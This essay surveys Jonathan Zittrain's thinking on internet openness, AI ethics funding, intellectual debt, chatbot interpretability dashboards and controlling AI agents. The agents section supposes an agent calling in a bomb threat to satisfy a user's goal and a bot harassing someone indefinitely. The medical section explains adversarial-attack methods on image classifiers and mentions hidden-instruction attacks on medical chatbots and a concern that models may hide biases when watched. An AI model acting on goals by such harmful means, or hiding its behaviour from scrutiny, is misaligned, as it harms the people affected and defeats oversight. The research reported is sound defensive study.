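# Jonathan Zittrain on AI governance, intellectual debt and controlling AI agents

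## From the open internet to a fund for AI ethics, up to 2019

Jonathan Zittrain is a professor of law and computer science at Harvard University. He co-founded the university's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, where scholars, technologists and lawyers study the internet, build tools for it and teach. Creative Commons, the system of free copyright licences, began as one of the center's projects. Zittrain's writing on artificial intelligence grew out of his earlier work on the internet, especially his 2008 book *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*.

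### Openness and its price

The book's central idea is "generativity", Zittrain's word for a technology's capacity to let anyone build new uses for it without permission. A personal computer ran whatever program its owner installed, and the internet carried any data that followed a few basic rules. In a summary of the argument, *Zittrain The Future of the Internet* (2008), he credited this openness with the defeat of closed rivals such as stand-alone word processors and the online services CompuServe and AOL. Tom Slee (2009), in his review *The Future of the Internet and How To Stop It*, identified two habits of the internet's designers behind this openness. They left users every job that users could do for themselves, which Zittrain calls the procrastination principle, and they trusted the people on the network, so they built in no identity checks.

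The same openness also allowed harmful code to spread. In the chapter *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* (2008), Zittrain describes how Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program on 2 November 1988 that copied itself from one machine to the next. Within a day, this first internet worm had reached an estimated five to ten percent of the about sixty thousand computers then online. It got in by exploiting a flaw in a common e-mail program or by guessing passwords, with the help of a list of 432 popular ones. Morris said that he had wanted to count the machines on the network. Administrators noticed the worm only because a bug in his code slowed their computers down, and without that bug it could have gone undetected for months.

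Zittrain uses the history of the telephone to explain why nobody simply repaired the weakness. In the 1970s hackers discovered that a tone of 2,600 hertz signalled to AT&T's equipment that a line was idle. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, and people used it to make free long-distance calls. AT&T controlled the whole network, so it could stop the trick by moving its control signals out of the channel that carried customers' voices. CompuServe kept a similar separation. Its subscribers exchanged data with the company's mainframes but had no easy way to run programs they found there. On the internet, data and programs travel along the same path, and no single authority runs the machines at the ends. Engineers could fix the weakness by separating the two, but then nobody could install a stranger's new program with a click, and the inventions had come from that ability.

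Hobbyists could treat a crash as a curiosity, but Zittrain expected people who kept years of letters and accounts on their computers to choose safety after enough crises caused by viruses. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), he predicted that they would choose "tethered appliances", which are easy to use and hard for their owners to alter, but which their makers can change from afar at any time. Examples included the iPhone, the TiVo television recorder and the games console. He did not object to any one of these devices, but he feared that they would replace the PC as the ordinary person's computer, so that new software could reach the public only through a handful of gatekeepers.

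He also feared what governments and courts would do with such devices, and cited TiVo's lawsuit against the satellite broadcaster EchoStar. TiVo sued in 2004 for infringement of its digital recording patents, and a Texas jury found in its favor. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recorder in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes already in customers' homes. The order was on hold pending an appeal when the book came out, but EchoStar could have carried it out with one software update. Police do not go from house to house to collect fake Rolexes from the people who bought them. The cost of doing so had protected owners of infringing goods, but it does not protect owners of tethered devices.

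Zittrain's proposals lay between leaving the internet alone and locking it down. In *Stopping the Future of the Internet* (2008), he proposed dividing each PC into two virtual machines. "Green" would hold tax returns and reliable software, and "Red" would be for experiments, with a button to reset it when one went wrong. He acknowledged that an infected Red machine could still send spam, and that a user who knew which programs belonged on Green would hardly need the division. He put more hope in shared information. Herdict, a small program from the Berkman Center (as it was then called), would gather reports from volunteers' PCs, so that anyone about to run unfamiliar software could see how many other machines ran it, whether experts did, and how often it seemed to cause crashes. The model was Wikipedia, where anyone can quickly undo the damage that open editing allows.

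Zittrain made several legal proposals in *Strategies for a Generative Future* (2008). He wanted online services to state whether customers could take their data with them when they left, and in some cases he wanted customers to have a legal right to do so. He argued that e-mail stored with Google should have the same constitutional protection against searches as e-mail on a computer at home. He also proposed "API neutrality". An API is the interface through which outside programmers connect their software to a company's service. A company that had invited outsiders to build on its API, and had come to dominate its market that way, would have to keep treating them equally, while a company that had never invited outsiders could keep its product closed.

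### Three critics and the App Store

Adam Thierer, a writer who opposes most regulation of technology, thought the book offered a false choice between open and closed devices. In the Technology Liberation Front's *review of Zittrain's "Future of the Internet"* (2008), he argued that the two could coexist and that many good devices would be a mixture. His own phone would run almost anything but slowed down as he added more to it, while his wife wanted one that worked, and he saw no reason for either of them to give way. He objected most to API neutrality, arguing that if Apple opened the iPhone to outside programmers and then shut them out, customers would go elsewhere and regulators would not need to step in. By September, he was calling the thesis "wildly out of touch with reality" in *another review of Zittrain's "Future of the Internet"* (2008), also for the Technology Liberation Front.

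Zittrain had anticipated part of this in the book. In a passage that Slee quotes, he grants that specialists will always be able to buy open PCs, but says this is not enough. Ordinary owners benefit from uses they never had in mind when they bought the machine, and programmers need that mass of owners for a new idea to catch on. So the two men disagreed mainly about how many people would still have an open machine, which neither could yet know.

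Slee was mostly persuaded. He had not seen such a clear account of why commercial web platforms threaten creativity. His complaints were about the writing, which he found repetitive, with a clumsy key term and an ending that "fizzles out a bit".

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, criticized Zittrain's key term, generativity. His review, the Internet Governance Project's *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (2008), praises the diagnosis but asks what the term means. At times Zittrain treats generativity as a property of tools, and he includes a table that compares duct tape with Lego. At other times it is the amount of control that users have within a system of people and machines. Mueller did not see how anyone could base policy on so loose an idea. He thought that politics and economics, far more than design, decide whether people are free to invent. Zittrain had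 pointed to North Korea, where the law requires radios that receive only official stations. Mueller thought the problem there was the dictatorship, and that listeners would need political change before the design of a radio could help them. He also found Zittrain's remedies so heavily qualified that he could not tell where they led.

Apple complicated the forecast by opening the iPhone to outside developers within months of the book's publication, and a Stanford CIS post (2008) included a joke about "the dangers of writing futurist technology books". Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) defended generativity as the right theory in their law-review essay *Dr. Generative*, but questioned whether the iPhone was as sterile as Zittrain had claimed.

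Zittrain returned to the subject in 2011, in MIT Technology Review's *The Personal Computer Is Dead*. He conceded that Apple had approved hundreds of thousands of apps, and that owners of Android phones could install software from outside Google's store. He now objected to the terms on which apps were distributed. Apple vetted every iPhone app and took thirty percent of its price, which Microsoft had never attempted at the height of its power. It had rejected an app by Mark Fiore, a Pulitzer-winning cartoonist, because the app ridiculed public figures, and relented only later. Apple had since opened the same kind of store for the Mac. A government that wanted something removed could now pressure two or three companies instead of having to pursue thousands of websites.

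In October 2025, for example, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, along with similar apps. Kapoor (2025) reported in *Apple pulls ICE tracking apps after Trump admin request* that the Justice Department had contacted the company. In a statement included in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department's Urging* (2025), Apple cited information from law enforcement about safety risks.

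Thierer was closer to right about invention. Outside developers wrote an enormous amount of software for the locked phone, and the mixed future he described is roughly the one that arrived. Zittrain was right early about control. His 2008 summary already called the mixture "contingently generative", meaning open for as long as the maker allows. Thierer had trusted competition to restrain the gatekeepers, but by 2011 few developers were leaving Apple's App Store over its rules. The removal of ICEBlock also partly supports Mueller. The App Store made the removal easy, but officials had to want it first, and none of Zittrain's proposed tools, such as virtual machines and shared crash reports, would have stopped them.

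### A fund for the ethics of AI

In the following years Zittrain's concern with gatekeepers widened from devices to the software that selects what people see. He warned in a 2014 article in *The New Republic* that Facebook could swing an election by adjusting its news feed to lower turnout among one side's voters, possibly without anyone finding out. In 2017 he had funding to study such problems.

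On 10 January 2017 a group of donors announced a $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million, as did Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, gave $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. The Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, a technology research laboratory, were the two academic anchor institutions. The research and grants together became known as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

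The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists the fund's principals. Zittrain and Urs Gasser, the centre's executive director, represented Harvard. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, and Tenzin Priyadarshi, who ran its ethics programme, represented MIT. Hoffman, Omidyar, Knight's president Alberto Ibargüen and the law professor Danielle Citron were also principals. Ito said in Robohub's *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* (2017) that he wanted a loose network rather than a new institution.

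Zittrain used the launch to describe "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people" in things as different as news feeds, loan decisions and bail scores. Sometimes that shift frees people for better things, but he worried that it can also separate large decisions from anyone who understands them or answers for them. His concern did not depend on machines becoming very clever, and he would develop it in 2019 under the name of intellectual debt. Gasser similarly told a student reporter, in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart*, that the centre was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", meaning the humanlike systems of science fiction. He was concerned that algorithms used by judges and banks might already be treating minorities unfairly.

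The fund made its first grants, totaling $7.6 million, in July 2017. The two anchors received $5.9 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, and seven other groups shared the remaining $1.7 million. For example, AI Now in New York was to study bias and health care, and the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge was to bring lawyers and engineers together on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The work began in three areas: media and the quality of information, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. According to a 2018 account by Harvard Law School, Zittrain and Gasser led on media, Ito led on vehicles, and Christopher Bavitz, a clinical professor of law, was a leading figure in the work on courts. Zittrain and Ito also taught a joint course for Harvard and MIT students. In one session, Zittrain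 complained that American privacy law keeps offering people choices when it should protect them. Ito suggested borrowing the duty of care from medicine, which is close to the idea of information fiduciaries that Zittrain later applied to AI agents.

The work on courts had the most visible result. In November 2017 eleven Harvard and MIT researchers, most of them participants in the Initiative, wrote to the Massachusetts legislature about programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to flee or commit another crime. A Senate bill would have required courts to use these scores in bail decisions. The researchers asked legislators to drop that provision, study the programs for hidden racial and gender bias, and consider having the state build its own in public view. The following February they backed a House version that left the matter to a study commission. Legislators put the more cautious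 approach into the final bill, which the governor signed in April 2018. It is hard to tell from this sequence alone how much the letter influenced them.

Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar, Ito, Madars Virza and Zittrain went further in "Interventions over Predictions", a paper from the same period. They argued that governments should stop using machine learning merely to forecast who will offend, and should use it to look for the causes of crime and ways to break the cycle. Jim Greiner, another Harvard law professor, did not share their pessimism about risk scores and thought the scores might well improve on unaided human guesses. He was running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk score in some cases but not in others.

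On vehicles, the Media Lab drew on its Moral Machine, a website that predated the fund and asked millions of visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. According to Ito, people thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save more lives, but they wanted other people to buy such cars and did not want one themselves. He concluded that the market alone would not produce cars that people consider ethical. The Initiative later expanded into journalism, with $750,000 for seven projects on AI and the news, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* page.

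### The charge against "ethical AI"

Zittrain knew that this work needed the companies' cooperation. He told Harvard Law School that he wanted closer relations with Twitter and Facebook, but also enough distance to report on them independently. In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent fourteen months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group, argued that MIT, at least, no longer had that distance. He wrote in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that the talk of ethics, which Ito had done much to promote, served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on its products.

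Ochigame reasoned that a government can leave companies to follow their own principles for a technology, require technical adjustments that cost them little, or restrict or ban the product. Companies can accept either of the first two but will oppose the third. He therefore argued that research suits companies when it treats a harmful system as a biased one in need of correction, whatever the researcher intends. His example was facial recognition. Several cities had banned its use by 2019, while Microsoft was lobbying for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

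Ochigame's inside evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded in 2016 and which the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement for California's courts on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The draft treated the scores as a technical problem that better data could solve, but Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use them. The four urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito agreed with much of their complaint and told a hedge-fund billionaire in writing that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in. Ochigame says that Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, acknowledged at a meeting in January 2019 that the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though they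 said they had begun with better intentions.

Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to requests for comment. Ochigame conceded that part of the research was useful, and that the Partnership's final statement recorded the view of many experts that nobody should be detained on a score alone. The charge has lasted, and Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted the essay in *Economies of Virtue*, a scholarly collection on the subject.

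Ochigame makes a good case that companies found the new field convenient and helped to steer it, but offers much less evidence that they decided what the Harvard group wrote. Most of the fund's money came from two technology investors, Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and Omidyar, who also funds The Intercept, as the essay discloses. The fund's first director had handled AI policy at Google. But the most damaging episode took place inside the Partnership, a separate body, and the researchers who objected to it belonged to Ito's own AI ethics group. In Massachusetts, people from the Initiative had asked legislators to refuse a mandate for risk scores, a position unlikely to help the firms that sell them. The essay mentions the Berkman Klein Center only as the fund's other anchor.

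Ito had left MIT by the time the essay appeared. He resigned from his posts there in 2019, after his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking of minors, were disclosed. He also gave up his visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and his seat on the board of the Knight Foundation, one of the fund's donors. The Initiative thus lost the head of one of its two anchor institutions, who was also Zittrain's co-teacher. Neither The Intercept nor the Initiative's own pages make clear how this affected the joint work or when the Initiative ended. The Berkman Klein Center page gives no closing date and still describes the work in the present tense.

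## Intellectual debt: answers without explanations, from 2019

In 2017 Zittrain worried about large decisions moving beyond the control of people who understood them or were accountable for them. Two years later he named part of that worry "intellectual debt", which builds up when people rely on answers that work without knowing why. He set out the idea in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), published on Medium in July, and *The New Yorker* ran a version the same week. The fullest account is his chapter *Intellectual Debt* (2022), in a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI.

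### Aspirin, banks and machine learning

According to the leaflet in a box of Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake, how it works is unknown. Zittrain begins there because such admissions are common. Drug companies have long worked by trial and error. They give a new substance to mice, and if the mice improve without obvious harm, they try it on people. The explanation may come later or never. Zittrain dates the discovery of aspirin to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995. He calls this a debt because people had almost a century of pain relief before the explanation, much as borrowers get the use of money before they have earned it. He thinks only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it.

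Zittrain illustrates the danger of intellectual debt with technical debt, the later cost of software that engineers patched to work instead of designing cleanly. His first example is a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012, which left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not post bail. Zittrain sees the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max similarly. Boeing put more powerful engines on an old design, the engines tended to push the nose up, and Boeing added software to push it down again. The company relied on pilots to cope if a faulty sensor gave the software wrong readings.

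Somebody once understood each part of a bank's old code, and the bank may still be able to find a retired programmer to read it. Nobody may ever have understood a machine learning model that way. Engineers know how they built Inception, Google's image recognizer, but not how it correctly identifies a particular picture of a cat. Zittrain grants that some methods produce models that can generate explanations, sometimes with less accuracy, but he calls them rare exceptions.

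Zittrain expects intellectual debt from machine learning to grow much faster than it did in pharmacy. Drug makers accumulated theirs in a single field, one product at a time, and had to get each product through trials. With machine learning, people in any field with enough data can likewise keep whatever works without knowing why, and in most of those fields a company can start using a model without anyone's approval.

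Most critics of AI at the time wrote about bias, mistakes and misuse. Zittrain agreed with them but also worried about systems that give correct answers. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and eventually do without the people who could have checked it. He compares them to a chicken that trusts the farmer because the farmer has brought feed every day so far. Someone who knows why a pattern holds has some idea of when it will fail, but a correlation with no known explanation can end without warning. For a time the divorce rate in Maine tracked Americans' consumption of margarine almost perfectly, so a program that predicted one from the other would have looked very accurate.

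Zittrain thinks people would lose some freedom even if every AI system worked as intended. For example, insurers' models might change the price of home insurance by the hour, and employers' models might score applicants higher for wearing blue, for reasons nobody can explain. People would need their own AI advisers to cope, and they would have to take that advice on trust too.

### Adversarial examples and asbestos

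An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. The change is often too small for a person to notice. MIT students changed the pixels of a cat photograph until Google's system labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain uses such cases to argue that an accurate system can still have gaps that nobody knows about.

Zittrain had worked on the medical version of the problem with Samuel Finlayson, an MD-PhD student at Harvard and MIT, along with Joichi Ito and three others. Their article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), drew on experiments that Finlayson had already run with a different group. For those experiments, reported in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018), the group trained three image classifiers, one each for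 diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a network already trained on everyday images.

The team attacked each classifier in two ways. The invisible attack moved every pixel a tiny step in the direction that increased the model's error, and repeated this twenty times while keeping each pixel's total change within a small limit. The other attack was a visible patch that works on any image. Each attack had a "white box" version, computed on the target model, and a "black box" version, computed on a separately trained model of the same design and then tried on the target. As a control, the team made ordinary patches from the real images that the model classified most confidently.

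| Images given to the model | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest X-ray | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

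Under the invisible white-box attack, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. The black-box rows probably better reflect real attacks, since an attacker would seldom have the hospital's own model. These tests still assumed that the attacker knew the model's design, which is fair because most published medical image systems used one of a few standard networks.

The *Science* article considers who would have a motive to fool medical AI. American insurers already use machine learning to screen claims, and doctors already adjust their claims to get them approved. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination, and to bill for the component diseases instead. Finlayson and colleagues expected the same pressures to affect images. If an insurer required a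 melanoma model to flag a mole before paying to remove it, a dishonest clinic could add invisible noise to the photograph, and a more scrupulous one could choose whichever camera angle got the mole flagged. The researchers suggested that hospitals store a digital fingerprint of each image when they take it, to reveal later tampering. But they opposed delaying medical AI until it was secure. Citing Zittrain's procrastination principle, they warned that early rules might guard against the wrong threat.

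In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern in medical machine learning and answered "Nowhere close!" He worried more about models being used on patients unlike those in their training data, and he could not find any insurer that used image models to approve claims. Researchers have since tried related attacks on language models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes tests on GPT-4o and two older models, using hidden instructions meant to make them discourage vaccination or recommend unnecessary scans.

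The *Science* article Zittrain co-wrote reports successful attacks on virtually every kind of model, including logistic regression, which is simple enough for a person to read. This is awkward for his claim in the chapter that a system with a theory of whiskers and ears would be harder to fool about cats. A readable model may make it easier to work out afterwards how an attack succeeded, but it doesn't guarantee that attacks will fail. Adversarial examples show that accuracy can be brittle, but they give less support to the idea that explanation would fix this.

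His comparison with asbestos holds up better. Builders put asbestos into walls and around pipes because it was useful, and later owners had to find it before they could deal with it. Zittrain expects people to build machine learning into larger systems in the same way and "forget about it". The comparison works even if models are not harmful in themselves, because engineers place one model inside another, the data it learned from goes out of date, and its accuracy falls without anyone noticing.

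In hospitals, replacing software often isn't much easier than tearing out a wall. Finlayson and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper that most hospitals in 2013 were still using a list of disease codes from 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990. By one estimate, the switch cost major health centers up to $20 million each.

### More systems, less theory

Models also take in data that other models produce. Zittrain imagines New York's subway running in step with the trains at Grand Central, and then with "smart" traffic lights across the city. Unlike a bank's technical debt, which belongs to the bank, intellectual debt can build up between systems with different owners and no formal connection, as in the flash crash of 2010 and a runaway price war between two booksellers on Amazon.

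He compares this to drugs whose workings nobody knows, where the tests needed to catch bad interactions "must scale exponentially". Suppose a city runs 10 unexplained systems, any of which might affect any other. Testing every pair takes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 tests. With 100 systems, it takes 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of systems, which is slower than exponential growth. But some failures may occur only when three systems interact, and 100 systems make 161,700 groups of three. If testers had to try groups of every size, each new system would roughly double the work, and "exponentially" would be correct. Most of these combinations would surely be harmless, but testers need some theory of how the systems work to know which ones they can skip.

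Zittrain worries most about research. Companies can use machine learning as easily as universities can, and Google and Facebook have more of the data. A company may be content with a prediction that works and may never publish it, so the academics who would most like to find the theory don't know there is anything to explain. Public funders who want quick answers also push universities to settle for predictions without explanations. Zittrain quotes a protein-folding researcher who, after watching an AI system overtake his field, complained that the most prestigious journals favored large data sets over new ideas.

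His remedies start with a "balance sheet" of intellectual debt, a public record of where people have used answers that nobody can explain. Some entries would need no action, such as a model's suggestion to put peanut butter and banana on a pizza. For health predictions, researchers could use the balance sheet to decide which explanations to look for first. To make this possible, he proposes that companies deposit copies of hidden data sets and algorithms with academic institutions once enough of the public relies on them. He points out that inventors must already disclose a technique to get a patent, and that cities make the renovation plans of private buildings public.

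Zittrain does not say how many users would trigger the proposed duty, or how the institutions would protect personal data. Access to a model is probably necessary for explaining its behavior, but a researcher who receives a copy still has to work out why it behaves as it does.

### Is opacity really a problem?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a different lesson from aspirin. Doctors have prescribed lithium for half a century without knowing why it steadies mood, and it has helped patients. He adds that plausible explanations have sometimes done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Where causes are so poorly understood, London would rather have thorough tests of accuracy. He wants regulators to limit each model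 to tasks on which it has passed such tests, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Insisting on a readable but less accurate model could mean missed diagnoses.

Zittrain could accept most of this, since he also thinks intellectual debt is often worth taking on. His best answer is that a test only covers the conditions somebody thought to test. A well-known pneumonia model correctly ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, but they survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered them, and the model's high accuracy would not have revealed the danger. London replies that this would be a misuse of the model and that the solution is to set clear limits on its use. That seems right, but somebody still has to recognize the misuse,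 which in this case took someone who knew why the asthma patients were surviving.

Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science, defends opaque models on other grounds. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes how scientists come upon an idea from how they justify it. He argues that a network that only suggests where to look does not need to be explained, provided that scientists check the result by other means. His first case comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. They found that three geometric measurements accounted for most of its success and used these to frame a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they corrected the conjecture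 and proved the new version, and the proof's validity does not depend on how they came upon the idea.

In Duede's other case, geophysicists trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then compared the forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not thought relevant explained nearly all of the variation in the forecasts.

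These are good examples, but in them people paid off the debt quickly, which is what Zittrain wants. Duede himself acknowledges that opacity matters when people treat a network's output as the finding or base a high-stakes decision on it, and he counts AI's breakthrough in protein folding among such cases. An insurer that rejects a claim because of a score is not using the score as a hint for further research. So the two men disagree less than it first appears, because Duede is describing careful scientists and Zittrain is worried about everyone else.

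In his chapter, Zittrain discusses a possibility raised by the writer David Weinberger: some things in nature may be predictable with enough computing power but too complicated for any theory that a person could hold in mind. The intellectual debt would then be permanent. Zittrain finds the idea fascinating, but he expects the problem to arise first in systems that people build and that only other AI systems can predict.

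### Paying some of it back

Chatbots can explain themselves in plain English, which the image recognizers of 2019 could not, but the explanation may not be the real one. David Bau, who studies the insides of neural networks, told Yascha Mounk in an interview that a model's written reasoning is worth reading and often revealing, but that studies have found it "not totally faithful" to what goes on inside. Medicine has a similar problem with software that explains a black box by fitting a simpler formula to its results. As Boris Babic and colleagues point out in a paper covered by HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the black box still makes the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even approximate explanations can help doctors use a system more accurately and justify their decisions.

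Interpretability researchers try to look inside models. Zittrain described one such attempt in *The Atlantic* in May 2025. According to Weaver's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), it began when the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it switched to addressing her as a woman. She and Martin Wattenberg, who run a lab together at Harvard, wondered what else a chatbot might be inferring. Their group built a dashboard beside the conversation that displays the model's running estimates of the user's age, sex, education and wealth.

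Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 because anyone can download it and inspect its internal state. They first had AI models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, sex, education and wealth. After each conversation they added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and recorded the model's internal state at that point, which is a list of 5,120 numbers for each layer of the network. Then they trained a "linear probe" for each category, which multiplies every number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time.

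A probe might pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's answers, so the team also tried changing the model's guesses about the user. They used a second set of probes to push its internal state toward, say, "wealthy" or "poor" while it was writing. They asked 30 questions for each trait and had GPT-4 judge which of two answers went with which setting. It matched them correctly 93 to 100 percent of the time. Some of the changes were disturbing. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to "poor", it said there were no direct flights.

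Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its guesses about age, sex and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days when he lowered his wealth setting. Three participants found that answers became more detailed when they set their sex to male. Five said it was uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, though one of them said that if the guesses were there anyway, "I'd rather see it".

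Zittrain describes trying the dashboard himself in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* (2025). He asked for a baby-shower gift, and the dashboard classified him as young, female and middle-class. The chatbot suggested diapers. When he mentioned the Upper East Side of Manhattan, the chatbot suggested Gucci. When he added that the baby was his boss's and that he would be coming by subway from a factory in Queens, the dashboard switched to working-class and male, and the chatbot suggested a blanket or a thank-you card. He worried about how businesses could use such guesses. By the end of a friendly chat, a car dealer's chatbot might have a good estimate of how much the customer was ready to spend. He therefore wanted companies to show people what their models assume about them and let them correct those assumptions.

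The dashboard reduces intellectual debt only slightly. It can show that the model has taken someone for a poor man, but not how that guess leads the model to suggest a shorter holiday. It covers four traits in one model, and the team trained its probes on invented conversations. Most of the 19 users were students or researchers. The team had to drop a non-binary category because its data confused gender with sexual orientation. Weaver reports that at a 2025 Berkman Klein Center workshop on the project, some participants thought certain probes reflected stereotypes more than insight, and others feared that models might learn to hide their biases under scrutiny.

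Commercial chatbots also store notes on their users in ordinary words. In *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, Schneier passes on a prompt that makes ChatGPT print the summary it has built from a paying customer's past conversations, under headings such as "Helpful User Insights". The prompt reveals only what the system has written down. Outsiders need access to a model's internal state to read its unwritten inferences about users, as the Harvard group did. The group had that access because Meta had published Llama 2. For models that companies keep to themselves, researchers would need something like the deposit of copies that Zittrain proposed in 2019.

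## Controlling AI agents, from 2024

The systems Zittrain wrote about in 2019 mostly gave answers, and somebody else decided whether to act on them. His July 2024 essay in *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", was about AI agents, which break a general goal into steps and carry them out with little supervision. He explained the argument at greater length that October in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast from Lawfare, which publishes on law and national security.

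### Three dials

Zittrain treats the difference between agents and other software as one of degree. He describes three dials that run from 0 to 11, and the higher they are set, the more "agentic" he calls the system.

One dial measures how far the software chooses its own means. Someone who gives a computer exact orders is naturally responsible for the result, but someone who gives it only a goal may be surprised by how the computer pursues it. In an example from the essay, a student asks for help coping with a boring class and the agent calls in a bomb threat. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think this example is far-fetched.

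AI agents also differ in how far they can act outside the chat window. Zittrain was shocked by how quickly OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside services, which allowed it to order a pizza or place a trade. Even a system that only talks can commit its owner to something. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could have a discount. The airline refused to pay it, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said.

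The last dial measures whether the software keeps running after its owner has left. A customer could pay for ten years of computing in advance and leave the software running. Zittrain imagines someone spending $500 on a bot that harasses an enemy wherever that person's name appears online. The bot would keep running after its owner had forgotten the grudge, and the victim might never find out whom to ask to stop it.

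He supports the argument with older cases. The Morris worm of 1988 escaped its author's control even though he knew what he was doing, and administrators could clean it up only because the network was small and experts ran it. In the flash crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while automated trading programs reacted to one another, though Zittrain notes that the investigations did not fully agree on the cause. He compares abandoned agents to space junk, which breaks into more junk when it collides and which nobody in particular has to clean up.

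Zittrain says new technologies seem to have two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it". He wants to act on agents in the early phase because, as with asbestos, it is easier to mark them when they are installed than to find them afterwards. This is a change of emphasis from his 2008 book. He told Lawfare that he was working on a sequel called *Well, We Tried*, though he still thinks the internet's openness was a good trade-off for a free society.

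### The $23 million book about flies

Zittrain's best example of what can go wrong involves no AI. Two sellers on Amazon each offered a copy of the same out-of-print book. One seller's program set its price at 99% of the rival's, to be slightly cheaper, while the rival's program set its price at 130% of the first seller's. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed, guessed that the second seller had no copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in and keep the difference.

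Each rule makes sense alone, but together they raise the price by 28.7% every round (0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287). At that rate, a $20 book passes $2.4 million after 47 rounds.

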